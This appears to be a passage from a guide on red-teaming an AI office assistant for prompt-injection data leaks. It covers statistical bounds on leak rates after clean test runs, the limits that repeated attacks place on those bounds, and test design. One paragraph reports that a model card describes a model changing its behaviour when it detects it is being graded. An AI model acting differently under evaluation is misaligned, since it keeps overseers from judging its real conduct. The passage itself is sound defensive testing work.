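None of these figures is for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and a newer model doesn't necessarily do better than its predecessor. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models. A company choosing a current model should read the injection results in that model's card. Fable 5.2's card has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).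 A fair comparison of the three models would need the same attacks, number of attempts and definition of success, with the same kinds of safeguard switched on.

Models may also behave differently in tests. Digital Applied notes that the Fable 5 card describes changes in the model's behaviour when it detects that someone is grading it. The office assistant's invented mailbox should therefore look real, with ordinary file names and plenty of routine correspondence around the markers.

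### What a result of zero leaks proves

Suppose the office assistant leaks nothing in 300 hostile runs. Its true leak rate may still be above zero. If each run has a chance $p$ of leaking and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper limit of the usual 95 per cent bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

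The limit is therefore about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a test with no leaks would be unlikely. For large numbers of runs $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$, so the company would need about 3,000 clean runs to reduce it to 0.1 per cent. A single leak in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

A system that leaks at the 1 per cent limit and receives one hostile message a week would have about a 41 per cent chance of leaking within a year. A test of 300 runs can show that a system is bad, or that one design is much better than another, but not that leaks will be rare over years of use.

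The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs often aren't. If testers write ten hostile messages and run each one 30 times, they have 300 runs but only ten different attacks. A message that fails once will probably fail again. If every repeat gives the same result, the test has only ten independent trials and the limit is about 26 per cent.

In Rall and colleagues' tests, six models leaked nothing in 1,068 attempts. If every attempt were independent, the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 0.3 per cent. But the attempts were variations on 89 basic attacks, and if the variations added no new information, the limit would be 3.3 per cent. The right limit probably lies between the two, so a test report should give the number of different attacks as well as the number of runs. Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by changing the message, the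 task and the target data than by repeating one combination.

Even a large and varied test can support a limit on the leak rate only for attacks like those it contains. If all the hostile content arrived by email, the result doesn't cover calendar invitations or shared documents. Attackers who adapt to a system succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest. The company should have some testers invent new attacks, and should repeat the whole test when the model, a tool or a permission changes.
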